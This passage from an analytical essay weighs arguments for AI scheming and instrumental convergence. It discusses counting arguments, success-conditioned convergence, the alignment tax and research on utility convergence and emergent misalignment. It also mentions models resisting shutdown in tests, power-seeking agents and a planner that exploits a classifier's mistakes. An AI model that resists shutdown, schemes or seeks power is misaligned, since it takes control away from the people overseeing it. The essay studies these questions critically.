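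Belrose and Pope go further and deny that a score inside a system is necessarily its goal. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the planner searches through enough plans, they expect it to find one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to find a plan to hack its own server. This is plausible for a narrow classifier trained on old medical plans, but less convincing for a system with a detailed model of its own situation.

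They conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their main argument can't support such a strong claim, because even if a count gives no reason to expect schemers, that isn't a reason to expect none. They do offer some reasons to expect none, but describe them only briefly. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to small clues that it could escape.

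The valid part of the counting argument is easier to see if we separate the two things it combines:

P(seeks power) = Σ P(g | training) × P(seeks power | g)

The sum runs over the goals g that a system might have, including none. Instrumental convergence is about the factor on the right. Suppose that an agent with an open-ended goal has a 90% chance of seeking power and any other system has a 5% chance. If training produces open-ended goals 1% of the time, the total is about 6%. If it produces them half the time, the total is 47.5%. The number of possible goals is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to decide which is closer to the truth. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem fills this gap with an explicit assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the data.

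### From dangerous plans to dangerous agents

Some writers try to avoid the question of what training produces. Zack M. Davis has argued that instrumental convergence is "a fact about reality" (the space of possible plans) and "not AI psychology". Rob Bensinger made a more detailed argument in 2023. He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as inventing software that can run a copy of a human brain at high speed. He thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. He writes that the danger is "in the cognitive work", not in some feature of the agent.

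As a prediction about AI, the argument is that any AI that achieves a very ambitious goal will probably carry out a dangerous plan, because most plans that would achieve such a goal are dangerous. This follows only if the AI's way of choosing a plan resembles the random draw. Suppose that 95 of the 100 routes across the warehouse that take less than a minute go through an area where people are walking. A robot that never enters that area would still choose one of the other five.

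Turner says that this argument is about what he calls success-conditioned convergence, not instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, whereas success-conditioned convergence means that most of the plans that would achieve a given hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Most routes across the warehouse could be dangerous even if robots with different goals had no subgoals in common.

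Turner argues that predicting an AI's actions from either kind of convergence requires assumptions about its psychology, by which he means anything that affects how it chooses its next action. Even Bensinger's random draw is such an assumption, because it describes a particular kind of planner, one that generates plans with a fixed preference about length and discards those that would fail. An AI with a strong aversion to lying would settle on different plans.

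The physical world still matters, because it determines how much success an AI must give up to stay safe. Turner calls this difference in the probability of success the alignment tax. Suppose a robot generates routes at random. One in 100 would get it across in time, and 95% of those are dangerous, so only one route in 2,000 is both fast enough and safe:

| Routes the robot can consider | Finds a fast route | Finds a fast and safe route | Alignment tax |
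|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 39% | 61 points |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99% | 1 point |

A robot that can consider only 1,000 routes has to give up a lot to stay safe, while one that can consider 10,000 gives up very little. But the size of the sacrifice doesn't determine whether either robot will make it. A robot that cares only about speed takes the first fast route it finds, which is dangerous 95% of the time, whereas one that refuses dangerous routes fails more often but hurts nobody.

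At one extreme, a task may have no safe solution, so the danger comes from the task itself, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever. At the other extreme, safe plans are as easy to find as dangerous ones, and any danger comes from how the AI chooses. Bensinger claims that most successful plans would be deadly, which places his example near the first extreme. His claim is an intuition about plans nobody has written. It may be right, but it would need separate support for each kind of task.

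On a literal reading, Bensinger doesn't make the mistake, because he describes only what would happen if someone carried out a randomly chosen successful plan. The shift occurs when someone uses this claim to predict what a trained system will do. Turner suggests a weaker claim that might survive his criticism: training a system hard for success may, by default, give it a way of choosing plans that selects dangerous ones, largely because dangerous plans are so common. Unlike Bensinger's, this claim is about training, and researchers could test it by training planners on tasks with a controlled proportion of safe solutions, then measuring how often the planners choose a dangerous solution when a safe one is available.

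### From similar models to convergent subgoals

The final argument is that the behavior of real models confirms the instrumental convergence thesis, because systems from several companies resist shutdown in tests or express similar preferences. But the thesis is about agents with different final goals. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, and their developers have trained them to be much the same kind of assistant. This shared training is a more likely explanation for the similarities than each model developing them independently.

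Suppose the chance of seeing similar behaviour is 80% if instrumental convergence is at work, and 70% if shared training data is the whole explanation. If we began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, seeing the behaviour would raise the probability of instrumental convergence only from 50% to 53%. Finding the same behaviour in more models that share the data would add little.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and more capable models had more similar utility functions. They call this growing similarity utility convergence. They don't present it as proof of instrumental convergence, and they test separately whether models value a situation because of what it leads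 to.

Utility convergence would make instrumental convergence harder to test. If all the models had nearly the same final goals, those goals could explain why they chose the same means. The preferences are also answers to questions, and a model may not act on the answers it gives. At most, the finding supports the claim that models with a lot in common share values.

Research on emergent misalignment reports another kind of convergence. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated topics too. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction in one fine-tuned model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour. When they removed that direction from the activity of models fine-tuned on different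 bad examples, those models behaved badly much less often.

This is good causal evidence that the fine-tuned models share a feature. It doesn't show that bad behaviour is a subgoal on which different agents converge, and Soligo and colleagues don't claim that it does. The models were all fine-tuned from the same original model, which may already have encoded something like "harmful character". Each set of bad examples could then have strengthened that feature. To find out whether the convergence extends beyond one original model, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models trained separately from the start, preferably on different text.

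Researchers could use preferences that serve no purpose as a control. They might ask models to choose between two colours or two made-up names, as well as between staying in operation and shutting down. If models agree just as closely about colours, instrumental reasoning isn't needed to explain why they agree about shutdown. Researchers could also compare pairs of models that share different amounts of training data. If agreement about colours fell as the shared data decreased but agreement about shutdown did not, shared data would be a poor explanation for the agreement about shutdown.
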